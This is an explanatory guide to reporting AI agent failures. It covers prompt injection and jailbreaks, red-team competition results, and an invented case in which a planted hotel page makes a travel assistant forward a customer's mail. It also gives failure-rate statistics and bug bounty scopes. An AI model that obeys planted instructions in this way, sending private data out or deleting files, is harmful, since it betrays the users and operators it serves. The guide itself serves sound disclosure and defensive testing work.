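# Where to report AI agent failures: model providers, application integrators and the gaps between them

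## Who builds an AI agent and who can receive a report about it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps. The model picks an action, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a message. Other software performs the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. Usually, one organisation trains the model, another builds the application around it, others supply the connections to outside services, and the organisation that uses the agent sets its permissions.

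AI agents sometimes do things they should not, such as sending private records to a stranger or deleting files that nobody asked them to touch. A documented, repeatable failure of this kind is a finding, whether or not any vendor calls it a vulnerability, and the person who has one must decide whom to tell. For ordinary software, the established practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and waits to publish until a fix is out or an agreed date arrives. This practice fits agents less well, partly because it is hard to say who the maker is.

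### The parties behind a single request

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant from GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns. A developer at an insurance company might ask Copilot to fix a bug that a customer described in a support ticket.

GitHub's software receives the request first. GitHub is the integrator here, the company that builds an application around a model, often one it did not train. Its software combines the request, some relevant code and a list of available tools into a prompt, then sends it to a model. If the developer has chosen a Claude model, the model provider is Anthropic, which trained it. A third company may host the model, since GitHub lists Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud alongside Anthropic as hosts of the Claude models in Copilot.

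Two companies may also filter the same conversation. GitHub runs its own content filters on requests and responses, checking for harmful or offensive material and, if the customer has turned this on, for matches with public code. For one model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also retains prompts and outputs to run its own safety classifiers.

The model can open the ticket only by returning a request to use a tool, which GitHub's software passes to a connector, a component that gives the agent access to an outside service. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI tools to data and services. The program that offers the service is called an MCP server, and the company behind the ticket system, a volunteer, or the insurer's own staff could have built it. The connector returns the ticket's text, which is added to the next prompt, and the model then proposes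 an edit to the code.

The insurer is the deployer because it runs the finished agent on its own data and decides what the agent is allowed to access. GitHub lets an organisation turn off MCP servers across Copilot or limit them to an approved list, and individual users cannot override these settings. Business customers also have to enable Claude Fable 5 before their developers can choose it.

A coordinator is a neutral body that brings the affected organisations together after somebody finds a flaw. Unlike the other parties, it has no part in the request. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.

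One company may hold several of these roles. CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists five (finder, reporter, vendor, deployer, coordinator), and CERT/CC has played all of them at some time. With agents, a company's role can also change from product to product. GitHub is the integrator of Copilot, but it also makes an MCP server that people use inside other companies' products, such as Cursor or Claude. In those products GitHub is only the connector maker, and it warns that the MCP policy an organisation sets for Copilot does not control access there. An organisation can also allow Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents to work in its GitHub repositories. Copilot has offered OpenAI models that Microsoft, GitHub's owner, fine-tuned, so two companies trained those models.

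Anthropic is both the model provider and the integrator for Claude Code, its coding agent. A report to Anthropic about Claude Code can therefore concern the model or the application, and different people may be able to fix each.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve reporting systems. The forms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accept reports only about the company's own systems, while CERT/CC and the public incident databases accept reports about anyone's. Recipients do not by default pass reports on to other organisations, so a finder who wants the integrator, the model provider and the connector maker to know has to tell each of them. The deployer can also receive a report and may be able to remove a dangerous permission the same day, but it cannot fix the product for anyone else.

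### The harness, prompt injection and jailbreaks

Engineers call the software around the model the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines it as the software that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow. Anthropic writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes action and verifies the result, repeating until the task is done. Without tools, the model can only respond with text. When an agent deletes a file, the model has requested the deletion and the harness has carried it out, so a finding may concern the request, its execution or both.

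Claude Code checks its permission rules between the request and the deletion. It compares each proposed action first with the rules that forbid actions, then with those that require asking the user, then with those that allow actions, and it applies the first rule that matches. An organisation can add managed settings that its employees cannot loosen. In "auto mode", a separate classifier model reviews actions in place of the user, so a harness can itself contain a model that can make mistakes.

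In a prompt injection, an outsider places text where an agent will read it, and the agent follows the instructions in that text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the tool hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model obeys it instead of assessing the CV. The support ticket in the Copilot example could contain an injection in the same way, because a customer wrote it.

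The weakness arises because a language model receives all its text as a single run of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. The developer's instructions and the candidate's CV arrive in the same run, and nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between them. Developers can label the CV as untrusted, and model providers can train models to give untrusted text less weight, but both measures only make the model less likely to follow instructions in the CV.

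A jailbreak is a user's own input that makes a model produce what its rules forbid. People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, but Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, objects that they are different. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text in one prompt, a test that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces.

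Jailbreaks and prompt injections have different victims, which affects where to report them. A user who jailbreaks a model is the attacker and usually bypasses the model provider's rules, so the report should go to the provider. OpenAI and Anthropic have set up bounties for bypasses of their safeguards, which the NCSC and the UK's AI Security Institute think could be useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. In a prompt injection the user is the victim, and it is less clear who should receive the report. Willison classes it as an attack on applications, which suggests reporting it to the integrator, but David C traces it to a property of the models themselves, which would make it the provider's responsibility. Both descriptions are accurate, so a vendor that doesn't want to handle a report can cite the one that assigns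 it to someone else.

### How disclosure works for ordinary software

Two international standards describe the usual procedure. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020) is the European edition of ISO/IEC 29147, on vulnerability disclosure; it covers the vendor's dealings with the outside world, meaning how it receives reports and how it informs users. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), or ISO/IEC 30111, covers what happens inside the vendor in between. Both are voluntary. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts the second to match what its staff have seen in practice. Put together, the steps run like this:

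1. The finder reports privately. Anyone may do so, amateurs and other vendors included. The vendor should offer a single entry point, typically an e-mail address or a web form, and a product security incident response team (PSIRT) usually looks after it.
2. The vendor acknowledges the report, gives it a place in its tracking system and keeps in touch with the reporter.
3. The vendor triages the report. Its analysts check whether the claim is correct and rank it against other reports. The PSIRT then works out which product division is responsible and sends the report there.
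4. That division develops and tests a fix, which may be a patch, a change of configuration or a workaround. The reporter can confirm that it works. Until release the parties observe an embargo, an agreed period in which the finding stays private.
5. The vendor writes an advisory, a notice telling users which products the flaw affects, how serious it is and what to do.
6. The vendor publishes the advisory and the fix, and deployers install the fix. Finders and coordinators often publish accounts of their own.

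ISO confirmed the disclosure standard, ISO/IEC (2018), without changes in May 2024. ISO/IEC is revising the handling standard. The scope clause of the 2019 edition names only vendors, but the working draft of the third edition, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes*, applies to "anyone involved in handling vulnerabilities".

A vendor's disclosure policy is its published rules on what outsiders may report, how, and with what legal protection. ISO/IEC 29147 requires the policy to give a preferred means of contact, but only recommends that it state its scope, meaning the products and kinds of failure the vendor accepts reports about. Legal terms and a disclosure timeline are optional.

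A bug bounty is a disclosure policy that also pays for accepted reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) sorts vendors' documents into bug bounties, disclosure policies that don't pay, and pages that give only a contact address. The unpaid policies set out scope and rules, and may offer recognition and some protection from prosecution. A vendor that declines to pay for a flaw may still fix it.

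### What the procedure takes for granted

Many agent failures fit these steps. If a coding mistake makes a harness skip its approval check, that is an ordinary bug that a patch can fix. ISO/IEC 29147 defines a vulnerability as functional behaviour that violates an explicit or implicit security policy, which is broad enough to cover agents. Piao and colleagues describe the view that follows from this definition, in which a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works through a database query or a language model. Difficulties arise because the steps assume three things that are often missing with agents.

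The basic procedure is designed for cases where a single vendor is responsible. In step 3, the PSIRT looks for the right division within its own company. ISO/IEC 29147 defines a vendor as whoever "is responsible for remediating vulnerabilities", and its note on the term includes developers, suppliers, installers and providers. In the case of Copilot and the support ticket, nearly everyone involved could fit that definition. Anthropic could train the model to resist planted instructions better, GitHub could make the harness ask before it acts, the connector maker could mark the ticket as outside text, and the insurer could withdraw a permission. Each could also say, with some justification, that another party should make the fix. The standards provide for coordination when a flaw affects several vendors, but this is an addition to the basic procedure, and someone has to notice that a case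 needs it.

The procedure also assumes that a defect will appear every time an analyst follows the reporter's steps. Language models are probabilistic, so the same input can lead to different actions on different runs. Willison reported in 2026 that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that, by Rehberger's account, works 80% of the time. An analyst who tried it once would have a 20% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Rarer failures are much harder to reproduce. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, and the runs are independent, an analyst who makes ten attempts will miss it about 60% of the time.

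Results can differ because of the setup as well as chance. Anthropic made auto mode the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions from a particular version of Claude Code onwards. In earlier versions, the default depended on the customer's subscription plan. Two people following the same steps may therefore be testing different approval rules. The model also comes in different versions and modes, and people access it by different routes. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the access route and the user's location, but most reporting forms have a standard field only for the model's name.

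Lastly, the procedure is written for flaws that a fix can remove. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker's data runs as a command. Programmers solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database can't run data as a command. David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix, because they don't separate instructions from data. He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, and to assume that some risk will remain. The ISO/IEC definition of a remediation includes changes that only mitigate a vulnerability, but a partial fix makes the reporter's check in step 4 hard to interpret. If an attack that used to work eight times in ten now works once in fifty, the vendor has made a useful improvement, but the reporter can still reproduce the failure.

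The more dependable measures limit what the agent can do once something has misled it, and they are often outside the model. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent reading a customer's ticket could then do only what the company would let that customer do. GitHub or the insurer could impose such a limit without changing Claude, even if the finder had sent the report to Anthropic.

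## Finding out who can fix the failure

An agent failure rarely has a single cause. When an agent obeys instructions planted in a web page, an attacker wrote the text, the model followed it, the harness carried out the action, and somebody had granted the permission. If any one of these had been missing, the harm would not have happened. *HarnessSafe* (2026) measured this for attacks that plant content in an agent's harness and take effect later. The complete attack succeeded in 25.8% of 279 cases. Removing any one element, such as the storage of the planted content or the later event that triggers it, cut the success rate to 2.5% or less.

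When deciding where to send a report, it is more useful to ask who has a control that would stop the harm, such as an approval step or a permission. If two parties each have one, as in the Copilot example, both should get a report, because either may be slow or refuse.

0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for AI products, has a quick first test for sorting failures. Its *Program Scope* classes a finding as an application finding if an attacker can "achieve arbitrary read, write, or execute through the application", and as a model finding if the attack changes only what the model writes. This separates most jailbreaks from most agent failures, but it sorts them by the kind of harm, not by who can prevent it. A planted page that makes an agent forward mail counts as an application finding even if better model training would also have stopped it. *0DIN Expands* (Eddings, 2026) adds that the programme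 considers whether a flaw affects one product, a class of products or products from many vendors. Often a finder can determine this only by swapping parts of the agent and running it again.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. A travel company sells an assistant that reads a customer's mail to find bookings, browses the web and sends messages. The company is the integrator, and it uses a model that another company trained. A tester opens an account, fills the mailbox with made-up messages and puts up a web page about a hotel. The page also contains an instruction for any assistant that reads it to forward the customer's mail to an outside address that the tester controls. When the tester asks the assistant about the hotel, it forwards the mail.

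The tester then runs the same request 40 times in each of four set-ups:

| Set-up | Runs in which mail left the account | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As shipped | 26 of 40 | 65% | 49.5 to 77.9% |
| Another provider's model, same harness | 22 of 40 | 55% | 39.8 to 69.3% |
| Same model, its provider's reference harness | 9 of 40 | 22.5% | 12.3 to 37.5% |
| As shipped, but sending needs the user's approval | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0 to 8.8% |

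### Repeat the run as shipped

"As shipped" means the current version with its default settings, in a fresh session each time so that nothing carries over from earlier runs. Repeating the test shows whether the failure is more than a fluke and gives a baseline failure rate for later comparisons, but it doesn't yet show who could fix the failure.

The interval in the table is the range of true failure rates that fit the count reasonably well. For x failures in n runs, with p = x/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval runs between the two values of

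(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when p is near 0 or 1. For 0 failures in 40 runs, it gives an interval of zero width, implying that the failure certainly never happens. The Wilson formula gives an upper limit of 8.8%.

Forty runs give a wide interval for the failure rate. If the tester saw 65 failures in 100 runs, the rate would still be 65%, but the interval would narrow to 55.3 to 73.6%. The extra runs are worth doing when a decision depends on the narrower interval. For example, some bounty rules set a minimum success rate for an attack, and the lower limit of 49.5% from 40 runs leaves it unclear whether the true rate is above one half.

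The report should also make clear whether its failure rate is for one attempt or several. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives both for attacks whose goal is close to the user's own task. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 13.7% of the time with one attempt and 32.4% with three, while the rates for Claude Opus 5 were 3.4% and 7.5%. A vendor who reads "32%" and tries the attack once will probably not reproduce the failure.

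It also helps to alternate between the set-ups instead of finishing one before starting the next. Popular harnesses get more than two releases a day, according to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026). If a tester does all the as-shipped runs on Monday and all the others on Thursday, the effect of an update in between could be mistaken for an effect of the swap.

### Change the model and keep the harness

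Some products let the user pick a model, and open-source harnesses usually work with any model. If a product doesn't offer a choice, an outsider can't run this test and should say so in the report.

In the example, the second provider's model forwards the mail in 22 runs, compared with 26 for the original. The interval for the difference, calculated by Newcombe's method from the two models' Wilson intervals, runs from the original failing 11 percentage points less often to it failing 30 points more often. The tester can conclude that switching to this other model does not remove the failure, but not that the two models are equally weak. Above all, the tester can't rule out the original model as a cause, because both models may have the same weakness.

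Two large public competitions have shown that models often share weaknesses. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran both on its online platform with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several model providers. Participants attacked many models in the same simulated situations, so the competitions were in effect large-scale model swaps.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded in making an agent break its rules. Participants could attack through the chat or plant text in data that the agent would read. Planted text worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for chat attacks. When the researchers tried successful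 attacks on other models, those that had worked on a robust model tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same provider tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks.

In the follow-up, which tested only planted text, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The attempts were spread over 41 scenarios covering general tool use, coding and operating a computer screen. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a specific harmful action without the agent's final reply giving it away. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

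Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks rarely transferred from weaker models to more robust ones. Those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

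These rates may overstate how often attacks transfer, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another. The researchers also ran each attack only once per model, and many attacks failed when repeated on the same model they had beaten. The models tested are no longer the newest, and newer ones may resist most handwritten attacks. But in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used an automated attacker to mislead even models that had a good public record.

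Given this lopsided pattern, an attack found on a strong model can be expected to work on a weaker one too, so seeing it succeed after a swap to a weaker model is little evidence about the harness. A swap to a stronger model is more informative if the attack stops working, because this suggests that training can prevent the failure and that the original model's provider therefore has a way to address it.

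Sometimes a failure that persists through every model swap does point to the harness. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) studied hooks, which are commands that a harness runs automatically at set points, such as before a tool call. If an attacker can change a hook through an update, the model has little influence over what follows. Attack success rates did not vary between models in OpenAI's Codex CLI, and had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points in OpenClaw and 2.5 in Claude Code. Because the way hooks work explains why the rates vary so little, attributing the failure to the harness is much safer here than it would be from the rates alone.

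*Trojan Horse* (2026) found something close to the opposite for code repositories that an attacker had poisoned. Changing the model inside a fixed harness moved the average success rate by 22 to 31 points, while changing the harness had a much smaller effect. The paper concludes that the model mostly determines an agent's security. That may be right for poisoned repositories, where the model has to judge what it reads, but it doesn't hold for hooks. No single answer covers all agents, so a finder has to test the failure at hand.

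### Change the harness and keep the model

Model providers often publish a reference harness, a basic agent program that shows developers how to use the model. In the example, the tester runs the same model in this harness, with the same mail and web tools, page and request. Failures drop from 26 to 9, a difference of 42.5 percentage points with an interval of roughly 21 to 59. Something about the travel company's set-up therefore makes the failure more likely.

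The test doesn't show which part of the harness is responsible. The two harnesses may differ in their standing instructions to the model, how they label text from the web, or how many steps they allow. The test also doesn't show that the reference harness is safe, since mail still left the account in nearly a quarter of its runs.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) report another large drop of this kind in *INFUSE*. They took 456 cases in which an attack had succeeded in a simple harness called Mini-SWE-Agent and repeated each with the same model, task and attack in Claude Code or Codex CLI. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again, with rates ranging from 9.3% to 35.7% depending on the pairing of model and harness. To check whether the route by which requests reached the model could explain the drop, they changed only the route, and the success rate moved by about 2.5 points.

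Still, some of the drop is probably due to chance. All 456 cases had already succeeded once, so some would have failed on a second try even in the old harness, just as many competition attacks did. *What Does a Harness Buy?* raises the same problem for coding scores, where people compare two harnesses without checking how much the score varies between runs of the same one. The tester in the example avoids this by running the original set-up 40 times and counting every run, including those where nothing happened.

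The harness that works best against one attack may do worse against another. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested misleading setup instructions. Claude Opus caught one attack in all ten runs in Claude Code, which has a checkpoint before each command, but refused in only about a third of runs without such a checkpoint. On a variant of the attack, GitHub's Copilot CLI did better than Claude Code, apparently because Copilot's built-in instructions stress security. *ClawSafety* (2026) found a smaller difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with attacks succeeding 40.0% of the time in one harness and 48.6% in another, but the most effective kind of planted text also differed between them.

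Averages can hide effects like these. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) ran 60,112 evaluations of six models, using benchmarks for traits such as bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rather than attacks. Two of the three harness designs changed the average safety score by less than a point. The third, which split a question into parts for separate model calls, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy benchmark by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A report that a harness is "safe on average" would be of little use to the owner of either model.

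### Remove or gate one permission

The easiest test is often to remove a permission or make the agent ask before using it, because the setting already exists. The travel assistant can ask the user before it sends mail, but this option is off by default. When the tester turns it on and declines every request, the assistant sends no mail in 40 runs.

This shows that an existing control blocks this particular harm, and that the travel company could turn it on for everyone. Customers can already turn it on for themselves. The model may still be obeying the page, so the tester should count how often the agent tried to send the mail separately from how often the mail went out.

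A study's result can depend on what it counts. Nguyen and colleagues added two systems that block actions outside a list derived from the user's task, and neither clearly reduced the rate at which an AI judge marked runs as compromised. This may be partly because the judge marks a run as compromised once planted text influences what the agent decides, so a blocked attempt can still count. The researchers also had to adapt both systems to a harness that issues free-form commands, which may have affected the result too.

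Even if the tester sees no failures with the approval step in place, two risks remain. Real customers may approve a request that the tester would decline, especially if the assistant asks often. An assistant that can't send mail might also pass the same information out by another route, such as a request to a web address. If the tester has tried only mail, the report should say just that the approval step stopped the mail.

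### Check whether a documented control failed to act

Vendors often document what a control will do, as with Claude Code's permission rules. If the harness runs a command that those rules forbid, the failure is an ordinary software bug, and the harness's vendor is clearly responsible for fixing it. The failure rate then matters much less, because one well-recorded run may be enough for an engineer to find the mistake.

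It is harder to say what counts as a failure when a control involves a model. A classifier that reviews actions will miss some that it should catch, and if its developer has documented this, a single miss doesn't contradict the documentation. The finder would need to show a pattern, such as a kind of action that the classifier never catches.

In the travel example, the help page describes the approval option accurately, and the option prompts for approval every time, so no documented control has failed. The tester can report the dangerous default as a valid finding but shouldn't call it a bypass, because the company can disprove that claim in five minutes and may then close the whole report.

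### Who gets the report

The first report should go to the travel company because it controls the approval setting and the harness, and the tests show that changing either would make a large difference. The report should include the as-shipped runs, the approval runs and the comparison with the reference harness.

The model provider gets a separate report. Its model forwarded the mail in 9 of 40 runs in a harness that the provider wrote, so none of the travel company's software was involved. This is also the result the provider can most easily reproduce. If the tester sent only the 26 of 40 figure, the provider could fairly blame the travel company's harness. *SkillHarm* (2026) supports dividing the reports this way. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded less often when it ran in another harness instead of Codex, but still more often than attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in that same harness. The paper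 recommends safeguards at both the model and harness levels.

The other provider's model also failed, but the tester has run it only in the travel company's harness, so the result doesn't show whether the model or the harness caused the failure. The tester should run the model in the provider's own reference harness before writing to that provider.

A company that receives a report may still move it between its own teams. OpenAI, for example, has separate bounty programmes for security flaws and safety risks, and may reroute a report between them "depending on scope and ownership". The finder can let OpenAI choose the programme, but this rerouting won't get the report to the travel company.

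### What an outside tester cannot see

All of these tests change a few settings and observe the results, without looking inside the agent. Integrators usually hide the system prompt, their standing instructions to the model, from users. The harness may also rewrite a request before the model gets it. In the design that Gringras tested, the software split multiple-choice questions into separate model calls and left the answer options out of most of those calls. Someone who saw only the question and the final answer would not have known.

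The model can change without notice. Many of the model names that Nguyen and colleagues used point to the provider's latest version, and the researchers warn that even fixed settings do not guarantee identical outputs. In the travel example, the tester picks the model for the reference harness by its public name, but the travel company may be running an older version under that name.

Filters are another possibility. Some providers screen requests by default, and Dziemian and colleagues asked them to switch this off so the competition would measure only the models. Ordinary testers can't ask for that. If an attack fails in the reference harness, a filter on that route may have blocked it before it reached the model, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the harness stopped it.

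None of this makes the results useless, but a report should keep what the tester saw apart from what the tester infers. "Your system prompt doesn't warn the model about web pages" is a guess that the company can refute by opening a file. For the travel company, something like this would be safer:

> From 2 to 4 September, we tested version 4.2 of the assistant with default settings. After reading a page we control, it forwarded mail to an outside address in 26 of 40 fresh sessions. When we switched on approval before sending and declined every request, no mail left in 40 sessions. A model of the same name forwarded mail in 9 of 40 sessions in its provider's reference harness. We think your harness makes the failure more likely, but we could not see your system prompt, the exact model version or any filters, and a difference in any of these could also explain the gap.

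The report should include the session times and identifiers so that the company can check its logs for which model version answered and which filters, if any, acted. An engineer can do this in minutes, and outside testing can't establish either fact.

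## Reading the rules on what may be reported

A tester who knows which companies could stop a failure still has to check whether each one accepts reports of it. The travel company might pay for a finding that its model provider takes only through an unpaid feedback form, or it might publish no rules. A company's rules also set out which tests an outsider may run without legal trouble, so the tester should read them before the first of those 40 runs.

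### What 264 AI vendors publish

The best evidence on these rules comes from Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh, who examined 264 AI vendors. They chose the vendors from product lists in nine AI categories by Gartner, a market research firm, and excluded companies that had only added a chatbot to their website. For each vendor, they searched bounty platforms, the web and security.txt files, where many websites list a security contact. They found a reporting channel for 168 vendors and none for 96 (36%). Of all the vendors, 40% had a bug bounty, 16% had a reporting policy that offered no payment, and 8% gave little more than a contact address.

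A vendor can have a reporting channel without addressing AI in its policy. Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mention AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The researchers collected 422 passages from those policies and sorted them by theme. When two of them sorted the same 100 passages independently, they agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Among model providers, 48% run a disclosure programme that covers AI, compared with 17% of other vendors. A finder whose tests suggest the fault is in the harness will therefore often report to a company whose rules don't mention the problem.

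The table shows how often the policies put some common types of failure in or out of scope. Model extraction means copying a model's weights or design, and a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

| Type of failure named in the policy | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
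| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, so they would shift a lot if a few vendors changed their rules. The two types that no vendor excluded describe what an attacker gained, while the types most often excluded describe what the model did or wrote. One failure can belong to both kinds. When a planted page makes the travel assistant forward a customer's mail, the failure is both a prompt injection and unauthorised access to data.

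Eight vendors justified their exclusions by saying that the failures had too little demonstrable impact, and seven by saying that the model was behaving as expected. Five said that nobody could reproduce the failures reliably, and four considered the risk low. Only two argued that a patch was impossible, although this is the reason OpenAI stresses most.

Piao and colleagues also sorted the vendors into three profiles. They call 46 vendors proactive because they make some provision for AI reports. Nine of these actively encourage such reports, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and integrators such as Atlassian and Skyscanner. Another 29 just add AI products or AI flaws to their existing lists, and eight send AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel. The largest group, the 115 "silent" vendors, has a channel for reports but no rules about AI. The remaining 103 are labelled "restrictive",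 which is slightly misleading because 96 of them have no reporting channel at all and only seven explicitly refuse reports about AI.

The study covers vendors' policies but not their decisions on individual reports, so it doesn't show how many prompt injection reports were accepted by the ten vendors that list them. A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, had such a policy but patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. The researchers also couldn't see the rules of ten private programmes, and their record of policy changes ends in August 2025, before several large vendors rewrote their rules.

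### What the current programmes accept

OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty excludes the content of a model's prompts and responses unless it has an "additional directly verifiable security impact" on one of the company's services. That rule left no obvious place to report an agent that caused harm without breaking into anything. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers agents that an outsider's text has hijacked, and agents that do other harmful things, if the report shows "plausible and material harm". Flaws in connectors and MCP integrations can qualify too, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and rewards go up to $7,500.

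Google has moved in the other direction, from two programmes to one. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier* an AI Vulnerability Reward Program that took over AI issues from an older abuse programme. Qualifying flaws include rogue actions, model theft, theft of sensitive data and help with phishing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek reported that the highest basic reward, $20,000, is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product. Google doesn't want jailbreaks or "alignment issues" in this programme and asks people to report them through the product's feedback function, in a request quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

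Anthropic has a bounty for flaws in its infrastructure and code, and asks people to e-mail jailbreaks and other model issues to a separate address. In May it closed its unpaid disclosure programme to new reports and sent finders to the bounty instead (Anthropic, 2026).

The table compares these rules with Microsoft's end-of-2024 rules for its Copilot assistant and with those of 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program, which accepts findings about other companies' products. The last two rows cover integrators, based on what Piao and colleagues found in 2025.

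| Programme and date of the rules | Accepts | Excludes | Where model issues go |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Security (November 2025) | Security flaws in its services | Jailbreaks, hallucinations, code that runs inside the sandbox as intended | A feedback form |
| OpenAI, Safety (March 2026) | Planted text that hijacks a user's agent at least 50% of the time; other materially harmful agent actions | Jailbreaks; content-rule bypasses without demonstrable impact | Occasional private bounties for certain harms |
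| Google, AI programme (October 2025) | Rogue actions, data theft, help with phishing, model theft | Jailbreaks, hallucinations, other content issues | Feedback inside the product |
| Microsoft, Copilot (late 2024) | Flaws that Microsoft rates Critical or Important | Injections that affect only the attacker; wrong or offensive answers | A separate route for offensive answers |
| Anthropic (May 2026) | Flaws in infrastructure and code, including Claude Code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | A separate e-mail address |
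| 0DIN, apps (April 2026) | Unauthorised reading, writing or execution through an application | Effects on the model's output alone | Its own model programme |
| 0DIN, models (June 2026) | Jailbreaks, leaked weights, sandbox escapes | Some topics and models | The same programme |
| GitHub (2025) | Some AI issues, without a reward | AI issues whose risk it accepts as a trade-off for usability | A side channel |
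| Cursor (2025) | No rules on AI, but it has patched an injection flaw | Nothing specific to AI | No separate channel |

"Out of scope" means different things in different rows. OpenAI forbids finders to submit model issues through its security bounty. Microsoft offers to review every submission, and its exclusions mainly limit what it will pay for. A finder who cares more about a fix than about money can therefore still send Microsoft an excluded finding, but should report an OpenAI model issue through OpenAI's feedback form.

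Notes further down the page can matter more than the main list of excluded topics. Anthropic writes that it is working on a general fix for flaws that bypass Claude Code's permission prompt. It still welcomes reports of these flaws, but will probably close a report as a duplicate if the general fix covers it. It also warns that in a mode where Claude Code accepts its own file edits, other software on the machine may run the edited files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on. Someone who read only the main list would expect a reward for reporting either problem, and probably wouldn't get one.

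Finders should also check whether the rules have changed. Microsoft revised its Copilot rules four times in their first fourteen months. One revision replaced the section on in-scope vulnerabilities with a reference to a separate severity guide.

The 0DIN programme is unusual because it pays for flaws in both applications and models. For applications, it pays $1,000 to $5,000 when an attacker can read data without permission, up to $7,500 when they can change it, and up to $15,000 when they can run commands. Its listed applications include the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf, so a finder can be paid for a flaw in an integrator's product even if the integrator has no bounty. For models, 0DIN pays $500 to $1,000 for a jailbreak, which most of the vendors' public programmes exclude.

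Some vendors pay for jailbreaks too, but in narrower programmes. Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic seeks universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that reliably get past its safeguards whatever the question. OpenAI runs a bounty for biological risks, and applicants must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement before they start. A finder who already has a jailbreak should read the terms of such a programme before joining, because the agreement may limit what they can publish.

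### How often the failure has to happen

Most programmes ask for a failure that their staff can reproduce, but don't specify how often it must occur. Anthropic requires enough detail to reproduce the issue, and Microsoft requires the issue to occur on the latest version. OpenAI, however, states in its Safety Bug Bounty that when planted text hijacks an agent, the behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time".

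The travel assistant sent mail in 26 of 40 runs, or 65%, but the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval was 49.5%. With 27 failures, it would have been 52.0%. OpenAI doesn't ask for an interval or say how many runs it will make, so a finder with a rate close to half has reason to do more runs.

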